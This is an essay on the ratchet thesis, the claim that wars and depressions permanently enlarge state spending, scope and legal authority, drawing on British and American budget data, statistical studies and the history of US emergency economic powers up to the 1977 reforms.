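# Crisis Ratchets and Emergency Powers: Does Mobilizing Against a Threat Permanently Concentrate Control?

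## The claim that crises permanently expand state power

The ratchet effect is the claim that state power rises in a crisis and afterwards falls only part of the way back. During a war or a depression, a government taxes, spends and commands more than its citizens would accept in normal times. It keeps some of that power once the danger passes, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. The name comes from the ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction.

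Two works gave the claim its modern form. Peacock and Wiseman's *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) traced British government spending from 1890 to 1955 and described a displacement effect, in which major wars raise public spending to a new and lasting level. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987, reissued in 2012), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that a series of national emergencies had permanently expanded the powers and spending of the United States federal government. Both accounts attribute the lasting growth largely to habit, with people growing used to heavier taxes in the British study and to a government that directs the economy in Higgs's.

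### Size, scope and authority

Whether a state has shrunk back after a crisis depends on whether one measures its size, scope or authority. Its size is what it spends and how many people it employs. Its scope is the range of subjects it governs, such as rents, wages or the sale of fuel. Its authority is the set of legal powers it holds, whether or not it uses them. Higgs makes nearly the same division in his encyclopedia article *Government Growth*, but he calls the third dimension "power" and includes the practical ability to coerce as well as the legal right. He adds that governments may grow in one dimension instead of another.

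For example, a government that hires a million soldiers at wages they will accept has to cover the whole cost through taxes or borrowing, so its budget jumps. A government that drafts them can pay them less, so its budget grows more slowly, but it gains a power over its citizens that the hiring government doesn't need.

The dimensions of state power also shrink separately. After a war, the army goes home and spending drops, but wartime rules may stay in force. New York City's rent controls, which Higgs notes date from the Second World War, barely appear in public spending figures. Conversely, war pensions and interest on war debt can keep spending high long after the government has given up all its special wartime powers. One dimension can also lag behind the others. The Social Security Act of 1935, which set up public pensions in the United States, immediately widened the federal government's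 scope and authority but did not begin to have a major effect on federal spending until two decades later. Researchers who study only budgets will therefore miss unused powers, and those who study only statutes will miss bureaucratic growth that needed no new law.

### A higher level or a faster trend

In an invented example, a government spends 10% of national income before a crisis, 40% during it and 16% ten years after it began, when life has returned to normal. Spending has fallen by 24 of the 30 points it rose, so most of the expansion was temporary. But it is still 6 points above where it started, and a believer in the ratchet may too readily attribute all 6 to the crisis.

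Attributing the whole 6-point rise to the crisis would be a mistake if spending was already climbing. If it had been rising by 0.4 points a year for unrelated reasons, such as an ageing population, ten more years would have taken it from 10% to 14% anyway, and the crisis would explain only 2 points of the rise.

Here are three examples of what could happen to those 2 points over the following ten years. In each, spending would have reached 18% without the crisis.

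| Growth after the crisis | Spending ten years later | Path without the crisis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points a year, as before | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| 0.6 points a year | 22% | 18% | 4 points |
| 0.2 points a year | 18% | 18% | none |

In the first row, the crisis raised the level of spending but did not change its trend. In the second, it also made the trend steeper, which matters far more in the long run. In the third, the crisis had no lasting effect, but spending took so long to return to its old path that an observer who looked only at the first ten years would have reported a ratchet.

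This estimate depends on the 14%, which cannot be observed. A historian who puts the earlier growth at 0.2 points a year will attribute 4 points to the crisis, and one who puts it at 0.6 will attribute none. Higgs also objects to treating crises as blips on a smooth trend, because each crisis changes the economy and the political system and so affects the trend that follows. If he is right, the growth before one crisis may itself have been caused by the previous crisis. Subtracting that growth is still necessary, but it would then understate the ratchet.

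### How emergency powers begin and end

Much of the argument concerns the executive, the branch of government that carries out the law, which includes the president or prime minister and the ministries and agencies under them. An emergency power is a legal power that a government may use only after declaring or finding an emergency. A state of emergency is a formal declaration that suspends some of the ordinary legal limits on government. *State of Emergency*, an economic study by Bjørnskov and Voigt of how countries use such declarations, reports that nine out of ten constitutions contain rules for emergencies. These rules set who can declare an emergency, when they can do so, and what powers follow. Ordinary statutes contain many more emergency powers.

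The Philippine constitution of 1987, whose drafters had recently lived under the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos, limits martial law in unusual detail. *G.R. No. 171396* (2006), a Supreme Court of the Philippines decision on a proclamation by President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo, describes the rules. The president may impose martial law for up to sixty days during an invasion or rebellion if public safety requires it, and must report to Congress within 48 hours. Congress can revoke the declaration by a majority of all its members, voting jointly, and the president cannot override the revocation. Congress can also extend martial law at the president's request, for as long as it chooses. Any citizen may ask the Supreme Court to review whether the facts justified the declaration, and the Court must decide within thirty days.

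The outcome when nobody acts matters most for the ratchet. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the people who want to keep the power have to win a vote. The same constitution sets a similar limit on powers that Congress lends to the president in a national emergency. As quoted by the Supreme Court of the Philippines, they "shall cease upon the next adjournment" of Congress unless Congress withdraws them sooner. A standby power stays in the statute book after its first crisis, ready for a later government, so the people who want to repeal it have to assemble a majority at a time when it is doing no visible harm. Between crises, a standby power adds nothing to the state's size and little to its scope, but the government keeps the full authority.

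Sunset clauses are weaker than they look because legislators can renew a law repeatedly, and the vote can become a formality. Each renewal is at least an occasion for someone to defend the power in public, but whether legislators treat it that way varies from law to law.

Wording from a past emergency can be reused even where no standby law survives. Arroyo's proclamation of February 2006 ordered the armed forces to enforce all decrees "promulgated by me personally or upon my direction". The Supreme Court of the Philippines traced the phrase to the 1972 proclamation that imposed martial law and gave Marcos the power to make laws by himself. The judges struck down the part about decrees. They also held that the president may declare a national emergency but cannot take over private utilities without an act of Congress. Arroyo had already lifted the proclamation, but the Court ruled anyway,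 partly because she might issue another like it.

### The old ideal of a dictatorship that ends

The belief that emergency power must end is much older than sunset clauses. In the Roman Republic, one of the two consuls, the highest elected magistrates, could name a dictator for a stated task. Usually the task was a war, but sometimes it was only to hold an election or drive a ritual nail into a temple wall. The other magistrates stayed in office under his orders. He could not take on business outside his task against the Senate's wishes or draw public money without its consent. Custom obliged him to resign as soon as he had finished, and dictatorships ended mostly because people expected them to. Recorded practice contradicts the six-month limit that summaries of the office often give.

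That expectation disappeared after the office fell out of use. The Romans stopped appointing dictators around the end of the Second Punic War, in 201 BC. By the time Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, and Caesar after him, more than a century had passed and the old habits no longer constrained anyone. Early in 44 BC Caesar became dictator for life. Assassins killed him within weeks, and Rome abolished the office.

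Political theorists, whom the Supreme Court of the Philippines surveyed in the same ruling, have looked for firmer limits on emergency power than custom. John Locke allowed the English crown to act for the public good without the law and sometimes against it, and admitted that a people whose ruler abused this prerogative could only "appeal to Heaven". Jean-Jacques Rousseau relied on a fixed term to limit emergency power. Niccolò Machiavelli wanted a republic to provide by law, in advance, for every emergency, because he thought rulers who break the law for good ends set a precedent for others to break it for bad ones. Standby powers descend from Machiavelli's proposal and share its weakness, which is that the emergency powers are always available.

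Legal scholars call such arrangements constitutional dictatorship. Levinson and Balkin (2010), in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, define it as a part of constitutional government in which some person or institution may make and apply binding decisions free of timely legal checks. They took the term from Clinton Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). Rossiter compared the crisis governments of Germany, France, Britain and the United States and concluded that no form of government survives if it rules out dictatorship "when the life of the nation is at stake". He set eleven conditions for its use. Among them, the people who will hold the power must not decide when it begins or ends, and the government must provide for its termination at the start. No measure may be permanent in character or effect, and afterwards the country must return as completely as possible to its previous state.

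Rossiter did not believe that any country had met these conditions. In a passage that the blog post *Is America at Risk of "Constitutional Dictatorship"?* (2018) reproduces, he wrote that no constitutional government had ever come through a period of emergency powers unchanged, and that the lasting change was "always in the direction of an aggrandizement" of the state's powers. This is a stronger version of the ratchet thesis than the one Peacock and Wiseman published thirteen years later. It carries some weight because Rossiter advocated emergency powers, so the admission hurt his own case. But he generalised from four countries and did not estimate what those states would have looked like without their crises.

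### Why mobilizing costs a society some of its control

Rossiter's position gives even people who don't object to large governments a reason to care about the ratchet. The reason concerns collective control, a society's ability to decide and change its own direction by acting together. A successful mobilization is the clearest evidence that a society has this ability. Factories change what they make, people accept rationing, and changes that ordinary politics would have delayed for a decade happen within months.

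A whole society cannot give orders, however, so to act fast it has to let a small number of people decide, with less consultation. The political theorist Carl Friedrich, another of the writers in the survey by the Supreme Court of the Philippines, described the problem as one of concentrating power in a government that had deliberately divided it. The people given this power come out of the crisis with new staff, information, precedents and legal powers. To take these back, the society has to act together again, without a common danger to unite it and against the people best placed to resist. So a society can successfully use its collective control in a crisis and have less of it afterwards. Proposals for emergency powers over artificial intelligence raise much the same worry.

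The argument's weak point is its step from a bigger state to a less controllable one. Peacock and Wiseman trace Britain's National Health Service both to wartime bombing, which made the voluntary hospital system unworkable, and to a public wish for state health care on a larger scale. The service was a ratchet by any measure of size or scope, but it is hard to call it a loss of collective control when voters wanted it and could elect governments to change it. Collective control is lost when a power stays with people whom voters, legislators and judges can no longer effectively overrule. The state's size is a poor guide to that loss, and a better one is its authority, especially authority that an executive can use without asking anyone.

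A society that refuses to mobilize may lose a war or collapse into disorder, which would leave it with less control over its direction than a society with an overgrown executive. Rossiter thought this settled the case for emergency powers, but it shows only that some of them are worth the harm they cause. The extent of that harm depends on how much power the holders keep, how long they keep it, and who can stop them.

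Rossiter also saw a harm that would remain even if those who held emergency powers gave them all back. Declaring an emergency concedes that the regular institutions cannot protect the state. Citizens may learn from a mobilization that they can govern together, but if they learn that only emergency rule works, the next declaration becomes easier.

### What would count against the thesis

Rossiter claimed that crises always expand state power permanently, so a single clear case of full reversal would refute him. Peacock and Wiseman were more careful, denying that social disturbances inevitably raise spending for good. They found no permanent upward shift in British spending that they could plausibly trace to the unemployment of the 1930s. Higgs took a position between these, claiming that crises usually expanded state power permanently in the twentieth century.

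Crises that did not expand state power are one kind of evidence against the claim. Higgs himself gives the example of the American depression of 1893 to 1896, when unemployment reached 18% and columns of jobless men marched on Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused it and kept the dollar on the gold standard. Higgs infers that a crisis enlarges the state only when prevailing beliefs already favour a larger one. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test. Unless somebody measures those beliefs separately and beforehand, any crisis without growth can be explained by saying the beliefs were missing.

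Government has also grown without crises. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a critique that Econlib (2014) quotes at length, points to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Figures in Higgs's encyclopedia article support this. In 1920 Sweden's government spent 10.9% of national output and Britain's spent 26.2%. By 1960 the figures were 31.0% and 32.2%, and by 1980 Sweden was far ahead. Cowen adds that many Western countries were already moving toward larger government before 1914. On this evidence, the wars may have affected when British spending rose more than how high it eventually went, which is the third row of the table above. Sweden is weaker evidence against the claim about authority, because countries with the same level of spending can have quite different emergency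 laws.

The cases that people remember are poor evidence for or against a ratchet. Suppose a government takes 100 emergency powers over a century, of which 20 last and 80 lapse. Each power that lasts acquires an agency, court cases, critics and eventually a historian, so books might discuss 15 of the 20. A lapsed power leaves a few lines in an old volume of statutes, so books might discuss only 5 of the 80. In those books, 75% of the powers became permanent, when the true rate is 20%. Scholars of the ratchet naturally study areas where state power has stayed or grown. For example, a recent volume on Higgs's legacy from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has chapters on war powers, government control of money and banking, and the military-industrial complex.

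A ratchet can also go unnoticed because people forget powers that still exist. A standby power that no government has used for forty years is as obscure as one that lapsed, and a count of agencies and budgets would wrongly treat it as lapsed. A fair test therefore starts from the powers that governments held at the height of a crisis, regardless of which ones lasted, and checks what happened to each in both the law and the budget.

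## Public spending after the world wars and the Depression

Economists have tested the ratchet most often on the two world wars and the Depression between them, because governments kept long and fairly consistent records of what they spent. British public spending rose from about 13% of national product in 1910 to 37% in 1955. Peacock and Wiseman noticed that it rose in a series of plateaus, each higher than the last. Between plateaus, spending peaked in 1900, 1918, 1943 and 1952, all years of war or preparation for war. Their explanation differs from Higgs's account of the American state on why government does not shrink back once the danger has passed.

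### Peacock and Wiseman on what taxpayers will bear

Peacock and Wiseman (1961) begin the chapter *Determinants of Government Expenditure* with the difference between voting and shopping. Shoppers have to pay for what they want, but voters can want better schools and still resent the tax that would fund them. In quiet times, people have fairly stable ideas about which tax rates are tolerable. Spending then grows at roughly the pace of the economy, because the same rates bring in more money as incomes rise. Meanwhile, the government accumulates plans that many voters like but that it does not dare to fund.

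A major war breaks this deadlock. People accept taxes and collection methods that they would have refused a few years before, and they go on accepting them in peacetime. Peacock and Wiseman compare this to saddling a horse, where the hard part is getting the saddle on. When the first Conservative government after the Second World War presented its budget, Parliament argued mainly about who should gain or lose from the changes and paid much less attention to the total tax burden, which was far heavier than in 1937.

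After the war, military spending falls and the government can afford some of its old plans. It also has new bills, such as war pensions and interest on war debt, and it may be running services it took over from charities and cannot easily hand back.

War also changes what people want from the state. Peacock and Wiseman describe an "inspection effect", in which a government that has to recruit, house and treat millions of people discovers how badly many of them live. The Napoleonic Wars exposed the poor schooling of Britain's "lower orders", and later wars drew attention to health and housing as well. Shared danger then makes voters more willing to pay for improvements.

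The last part of the model, the concentration process, concerns which level of government does the spending. Even in peacetime, better transport and communications shift responsibility towards central government, because people learn what services others enjoy and ask for the same. Local pride and politics slow this shift. In a war, the central government raises the new taxes, and objections to losing local independence seem petty. After 1945, for example, Britain moved hospitals from local councils to a separate authority. This part of the model bears most directly on who holds power, because a country can centralize control without spending more.

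Peacock and Wiseman also explain why displacement cannot always be upward. If it were, the state would eventually control the whole economy, and that prospect might provoke an upheaval that cut the state back.

### Higgs on why retrenchment stops short

In *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs divides a crisis into five stages: normal life before it, rapid expansion of government, a period at the expanded size, retrenchment, and normal life afterward. His diagram shows government growing at the same rate in the first and last stages, but he assumes this only for simplicity and concedes that it is doubtful. His thesis requires only a sharp expansion followed by a retrenchment that leaves government larger than it would have been if its pre-crisis growth had continued.

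In Peacock and Wiseman's account, taxpayers know what they are paying and get used to it, whereas Higgs argues that citizens never see the full cost. He describes how this worked in *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organisation. During the First World War the United States built up armed forces of four million, drafting 72% of those who joined after it declared war. It also took over the railways and telephones and managed the supply of food, coal and raw materials. Hiring those soldiers and buying those supplies at market prices would have cost the Treasury much more. Federal revenue still rose by nearly 400% in two years, and the national debt went from $1.2 billion in 1916 to $25.5 billion in 1919, but these figures left out much of what the war took from people.

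Hidden costs make controls look better than they were, and Higgs's essay puts most weight on the resulting change in ideology. The people who had run the economy during World War I remained convinced that federal controls had won the war. Fifteen years later, Franklin Roosevelt's government used the wartime measures as models for fighting the Depression, which Roosevelt called "a crisis in our national life comparable to war". The victory of 1945 had a similar effect, and in 1946 Congress passed the Employment Act, which made the federal government responsible for managing the economy in peacetime.

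New agencies also acquire staff and clients with a reason to defend them, while each taxpayer loses too little to organise against them. The American government created the War Finance Corporation to fund war industries, but the agency went on to subsidise exporters and farmers until the mid-1920s. Courts can preserve a wartime power too, because a judgment that allows it becomes a precedent. The Supreme Court upheld restrictions on speech from the First World War, and in the Second World War the government used the Espionage Act of 1917 to bar scores of newspapers from the mail.

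Higgs's causes are harder to measure than Peacock and Wiseman's because tax burdens are recorded every year, while changes in belief have to be inferred from what people wrote and voted for. Inferring a change in belief from the growth of government, then using that change to explain the growth, would be circular. Higgs's link between the First World War and the New Deal avoids this problem because officials in the 1930s copied particular wartime institutions.

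### What the United States dismantled

The American war economy of 1918 had more than 5,000 boards, committees and agencies, and the government abolished most of its controls quickly. The table, drawn from the FEE essay, lists the main powers and agencies that ended and those that lasted.

| | Ended | Lasted |
|---|---|---|
| After 1918 | The draft, when the armistice took effect; by the end of 1920, the Food, Fuel and Railroad Administrations, the War Industries Board and the War Labor Board | Much of the federal role in railways and shipping; some powers that moved into ordinary departments; wartime prohibition of alcohol, which became a constitutional amendment |
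| After 1945 | Most of the agencies that had fixed prices, rationed goods and allocated materials | Trade controls, which moved to the State Department; rent controls in New York City; an income tax paid by most workers |

Most of the emergency apparatus in place at the height of each war later lapsed. Even Prohibition ended, when the United States repealed the amendment in 1933. A small part of the wartime controls remained, including some important ones.

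Taxation changed much more than regulation after 1945. Americans filed 15 million income tax returns in 1940 and 50 million in 1945. According to the FEE essay, inflation-adjusted federal tax collections in the late 1940s averaged four times those of the late 1930s. This is closer to Peacock and Wiseman's model than to Higgs's, because the most durable change was one taxpayers could see on their own returns.

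The draft is harder to classify. It ended within a day of the 1918 armistice, but the government reimposed it in 1948 and Congress extended it repeatedly for the next 25 years. The Cold War had begun by 1948, so the draft of the 1950s may owe more to a new threat than to habits left over from earlier wars.

### What the budgets show

All figures below are shares of gross national product. The British figures cover central and local government and come from *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) and a companion chapter, *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*. The civil column excludes defence, interest on the national debt, war pensions and compensation for war damage. From 1910 on, its figures are Peacock and Wiseman's spending totals divided by their estimates of national product. The American figures come from the FEE essay and cover only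 federal spending.

| Year | UK, all public spending | UK, civil spending | US, federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1792, before the French wars | 11% | – | – |
| 1814, during the French wars | 29% | – | – |
| 1822 | 19% | – | – |
| 1841 | 11% | 3% | – |
| 1890 | 9% | 5% | – |
| 1910 | 13% | 8% | under 2% (1914) |
| 1920 | 26% | 11% | – |
| 1928 | 24% | 13% | – |
| 1938 | 30% | 16% | 10% (1939) |
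| 1950 | 40% | 26% | 15% (1949) |
| 1955 | 37% | 22% | – |

Government spending peaked far above any of these twentieth-century figures during the world wars. In the United States, the Second World War raised the share taken by government at all levels by about 35 percentage points, according to a comparison on Econlib. Measured against that rise, most wartime spending disappeared, and the argument is about the part that remained.

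After the Napoleonic Wars, spending eventually fell all the way back to its old share. In 1822, seven years after Waterloo, it was still 8 points higher, and an observer would have mistaken the slow reversal for a ratchet. By 1841 it was back at 11%. Peacock and Wiseman say that the governments of the time knew a war could raise spending permanently and worked to prevent it. William Gladstone, who ran the Treasury for much of the mid-century, spoke of "the saving of candle ends". The complete reversal shows that displacement depends on what governments and voters want.

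The First World War permanently raised total public spending, but civil spending rose only slightly at first. Between 1910 and 1920 the total rose by 13 points and civil spending by about 2, with defence and debt interest accounting for most of the rest. By 1928 defence took a smaller share of national product than in 1910, but the total had barely fallen because civil spending had risen further and debt interest remained high. The tax-tolerance model predicts this pattern, since voters had accepted high taxes for the war and the government found other uses for the money.

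The Depression had less lasting effect on public spending in Britain. Total spending rose from 26% of national product in 1933 to 30% in 1938, but rearmament explains the whole increase, since the civil share was 16% in both years. Because the state had already begun to expand for the Second World War, 1938 is also a poor baseline for measuring that war's effect. The civil share rose by 10 percentage points between 1938 and 1950, then fell by 4 points by 1955. Economic growth caused that fall, since civil spending was still rising in money terms.

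These numbers don't show how much of the growth would have happened without the wars. Peacock and Wiseman admit that if British spending had kept growing as it did just before 1914, its share in 1955 would have been about what it actually was. They dismiss the calculation as "the world of 'might have been'", but testing the ratchet thesis requires such a comparison, because the thesis is that the wars left spending higher than it would otherwise have been.

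How much of the growth in the government's share since 1910 is due to the wars depends heavily on how one extends the earlier trend. From 1890 to 1910 the share rose by 4 points, and at that pace it would have reached 22% in 1955, 15 points short of the actual figure. But spending in constant prices grew by about 3.5% a year over the same period. If that growth had continued, and the economy had grown as it actually did, the share in 1955 would have been 35%, only 2 points short. The wars would account for most of the growth since 1910 under the first projection and almost none of it under the second.

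### Statistical tests

Later economists used longer series and formal tests to distinguish a lasting shift from ordinary growth, and they have not agreed. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, looked for structural breaks, or dates when the behaviour of a series changes, in British public spending as a share of national income since 1836. They found four, two of which coincided with major social upheavals. This only partly supports the displacement effect, because the other two breaks show that spending can shift abruptly for other reasons.

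Two studies of the United States reach nearly opposite conclusions about which war mattered. Holcombe examined federal spending since 1800 in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993). The raw figures appear to show ratchets at the Civil War, the Depression and both world wars. After he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Depression stood out clearly. Both were closely tied to a change in the underlying growth trend.

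Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori, in *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, found a ratchet around the Second World War but not the First. As defence spending rose, taxes went up and transfers (payments such as pensions and benefits) went down. When defence spending fell again, taxes fell by less per unit of that spending than they had risen, and transfers rose by more than they had fallen. The authors suggest that the war's taxes ended up paying for a larger welfare state because more people could vote by the 1940s, or because the Depression had changed ideas of social justice.

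The two results are compatible because the studies use different baselines. Federal spending had been on a steeper path since the Depression, and Holcombe does not count a post-war level on that path as a ratchet. Beetsma and colleagues look only at the rise and fall around the war itself, so they count a tax increase that outlasts the war even if the earlier trend would eventually have produced it. Holcombe's baseline is better for deciding whether the war enlarged the state in the long run. The other study is better at showing how the state grew, through taxes that were raised for the army and then kept to fund other spending.

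Some economists think that ordinary recessions can work as small ratchets. Spending on unemployment benefits and public works rises in a slump, and politicians are slow to cut it in the recovery. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2004) found that in rich countries from 1975 to 1998, spending as a share of national income rose in recessions and fell only part of the way back in expansions. An earlier version of the paper estimated the long-run effect at about 2% of national income. This is small compared with the growth over the twentieth century, when the share rose by tens of points in some countries.

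Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested this version over a much longer period, using Swedish data from 1800 to 2006 and British data from 1830. Stripped of its technical corrections, their equation is:

change in spending share = a + b₁ × (income above trend) + b₂ × (income below trend)

Spending and income are in logarithms, so changes are roughly percentages, and income below trend enters as a negative number. If governments spend more freely in bad times, both b₁ and b₂ are negative. A ratchet requires b₂ to be more negative than b₁. If b₁ is −0.2 and b₂ is −0.5, for example, a slump that puts income 2% below trend raises the spending share by 1%, and an equally large boom lowers it by only 0.4%. The share is then 0.6% higher after one slump and one boom, and it keeps rising over repeated cycles.

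Interwar Britain fit the ratchet most clearly. The difference there was statistically significant, though the sample was small. Sweden showed a similar but weaker pattern that could have been chance. In Britain after 1948, lopsided responses added close to 10 percentage points to the spending share by 1984, about 70% of its growth. But the extra growth came from spending that rose quickly in good times, which is not the kind of ratchet that was predicted. Durevall and Henrekson conclude that the ratchet is not a general explanation of government growth.

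Durevall and Henrekson also criticise an American study that supports the displacement effect. The economist Brian Goff found that shocks to government spending between 1889 and 1995 tended to persist, particularly after 1930. But if cuts persist as well as increases, spending rises over time only when the increases are larger or more frequent, and Durevall and Henrekson point out that Goff's models did not test for this. His result fits half of the ratchet thesis, that a state enlarged by a crisis stays enlarged, but does not show whether crises usually enlarge it.

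### Sweden and the other explanations

Sweden, Cowen's counterexample, was neutral in both world wars and still developed a large state. The economist Bryan Caplan once abandoned Higgs's theory because of this example, but he changed his mind after looking at the data. On Econlib, he pointed out that the Second World War raised the Swedish government's share of national product by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States. Sweden didn't fight, but it still experienced the crisis because it spent heavily to stay out of the war.

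Cowen replied that this strengthened his case, because Swedish spending returned to its long-run path after the war. Caplan answered that the path had steepened in the 1930s and that the post-war cuts were incomplete. Higgs joined the discussion to object that it had little to do with his actual claim.

In Durevall and Henrekson's longer series, Swedish spending did not return to its old level after the First World War. This supports Caplan, since Sweden was neutral then too. After the Second World War, rapid and continuous growth in the 1950s and 1960s obscured any displacement, which supports Cowen. The Swedish state grew mostly in decades of peace and prosperity, so anyone who attributes that growth to war taxes has to explain why the effect took so long to appear.

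The growth in public spending has several competing explanations. The oldest is Wagner's law, the German economist Adolph Wagner's late nineteenth-century argument that governments take a rising share of income as countries grow richer. Durevall and Henrekson found that British and Swedish data fit this law from about 1860 to 1913 and from 1920 to the mid-1970s, when both countries were building public schools, health care and pensions. The law did not fit before 1860 or after the 1970s, and to explain the later years they had to include the number of children and old people per working-age adult. A country that has promised schooling and pensions to everyone spends more when it has more pupils and pensioners, whether or not it has fought a war.

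Cowen (2021), in *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?*, argues that big government was partly a result of technology, because large organisations need communications and coordination that became possible only in the late nineteenth century. This would help to explain the contrast between 1815 and 1918. A government that cannot track the incomes of millions of people finds it hard to keep a mass income tax after a war, however willing the taxpayers are. Technology explains less about timing, since telephones and typewriters spread gradually while spending jumped. The explanations can therefore be combined, with technology limiting how large a state could become and wars affecting when it grew.

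Gordon Tullock is less hopeful in *Government Spending*, the encyclopedia article from which Caplan took his Swedish figures. American spending hardly rose as a share of income between 1790 and 1929, except for wartime increases that wore off, and then began a rapid and steady climb. Tullock thought economists had no explanation for either period.

Sweden also had a crisis that shrank the state. Public spending peaked in 1982 and 1993, both during economic crises, and fell after each. It was 60% of national income in 1980 and 54% in 2006. In the 1990s the government reformed pensions by capping what it paid and linking payments to the country's total wages. Durevall and Henrekson argue that high taxes had been doing damage since the 1970s, but that governments cut spending only after a severe crisis. In their account, Peacock and Wiseman's mechanism worked in reverse, with a shock changing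 what voters would tolerate and spending settling at a lower level.

### What spending leaves out

Higgs objects to all these tests because he thinks a budget is a poor measure of government power. He imagines cities that stop running sewage plants and instead order every household to treat its own waste to a strict standard. Public spending would fall, so government would be smaller by the usual measure, even though it would be commanding more people to do more things. Conscription also makes budgets understate government power, and they understate it most in the years when governments conscript most.

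O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that war permanently widened the scope of government regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government, a difference that Higgs expected. They had started from two rival predictions, Higgs's and that of the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that wars can break up entrenched interest groups and so make room for freer markets. The average across countries may hide some that fit Higgs's prediction and others that fit Olson's. Still, this is the best evidence here that tests based on spending can miss a ratchet.

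Higgs's preferred measure is also difficult to apply, because it requires deciding what counts as more government. He treats a price control as state power and an uncontrolled price as its absence. But uncontrolled prices also depend on property and contract law, which courts and police enforce, so a new rule may change whom the state protects without making it more powerful. During the Second World War the American government seized more than 60 industrial facilities, mostly, according to the FEE essay, to impose terms that favoured labour unions in disputes with management. A factory owner would see this as an expansion of state power, while a union member might think the state had only shifted its support from management to labour. The objection is weaker for powers that no private person had held before. The draft put men under more state control than if they could refuse to serve, and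 the number of FBI agents rose from 785 in 1939 to 4,370 in 1945.

Both models also assume that a crisis ends, so that the state before it can be compared with the state after it. In the United States, the Second World War ran into the Cold War, and from 1950 the military and its suppliers took an average of 7.7% of national product for four decades. Economists have recently extended Higgs's model to overlapping crises and to rival states, including the United States and China, that each treat the other's expansion as a new emergency. For such rivals the retrenchment stage may never arrive, and spending can then stay high for decades with no post-crisis year against which to measure a ratchet.

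## American emergency economic powers since 1917

One way to look for a ratchet in legal authority is to follow a single law through its successive uses, since budgets do not measure authority. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. Most of the act concerned trade and property linked to Germany and its allies, but section 5(b) let the president regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign exchange, gold and credit, except credit transactions carried out wholly within the United States.

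### From war to any emergency

In March 1933, as panicked depositors withdrew their money from banks across the country, Franklin Roosevelt used section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act to close every bank in the United States. His legal basis was doubtful because the country was at peace and most of the business he stopped was domestic. Three days later, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day. The act approved the closure, removed section 5(b)'s exception for domestic transactions and extended the section to any national emergency that a president declared. Within a month, Roosevelt used it to make Americans hand in most of their gold.

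Presidents continued to find new uses for section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act. In 1941 Roosevelt used it to restrict consumer credit, and the Federal Reserve set minimum down payments on cars and refrigerators. After Pearl Harbor, Congress widened the section again to cover foreign-owned property and added the power to regulate "importation". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 kept that word, and the Trump administration relied on it in 2025 to justify tariffs.

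Emergencies also had no expiry date. Harry Truman declared one in December 1950, as Chinese troops drove back United Nations forces in Korea. In January 1968, more than fourteen years after the fighting in Korea had stopped, Lyndon Johnson cited Truman's emergency when he restricted American companies' investment abroad to protect the dollar.

The closest precedent for the 2025 tariffs came in August 1971, when Richard Nixon put a 10% surcharge on many imports during a crisis over the dollar. He cited ordinary trade laws, and the government turned to the 1917 act only after importers sued. In 1975 a specialist appeals court accepted in *Yoshida* that the act authorized the surcharge. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff ruling discussed below, the Supreme Court stressed how modest the surcharge was. It lasted less than five months, and after exceptions the effective rate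 was 4.8%.

### What the Senate found

In 1973 the Senate set up a special committee, led by the Democrat Frank Church and the Republican Charles Mathias, to examine the emergencies then in force. It found four, which Little lists in an article for History.com: Roosevelt's bank emergency, one declared by Truman, and two declared by Nixon, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971.

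The committee's report of November 1973 listed 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president extraordinary powers in an emergency, including powers to seize property, control transport and communications, restrict travel and send troops abroad. The committee's staff had to compile the list from the statute books because no complete one existed. According to the report, most Americans had lived their whole lives under emergency rule. Few would have noticed, because most of the provisions were standby powers.

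The committee recommended that Congress end the four emergencies, repeal obsolete statutes and set a regular procedure for declaring, reviewing and ending future emergencies. Congress had considerable power to make these changes because, as Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, whereas many other constitutions give them directly to the head of state.

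### The reforms of 1976 and 1977

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers presidents held under the four old emergencies, effective September 1978. The act does not define an emergency, but a president who declares a new one must publish the declaration, name the statutes he intends to use and report the costs to Congress every six months. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless he renews it. The act originally also let Congress end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which requires a majority vote in both houses and cannot be vetoed.

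Congress left section 5(b) out of this reform because trade embargoes and other sanctions depended on it. The next year, a House committee complained that successive presidents had turned the section "into something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 confined section 5(b) to wartime and created a narrower power for peacetime. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The act omitted the powers over gold and purely domestic transactions that Roosevelt had used. Existing embargoes could continue, and the one on Cuba still rests on the 1917 act.

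| Period | When the president could use the economic powers | How an emergency ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1933–1976 | In war, or in any emergency he declared | The president or a new law had to end it |
| 1977–1983 | In war, or in an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat | It lapsed after a year unless he renewed it; majorities of both houses could end it sooner |
| Since 1985 | As in 1977 | It lapses after a year unless he renews it; Congress needs his signature, or two-thirds of both houses |

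### How Congress lost its veto

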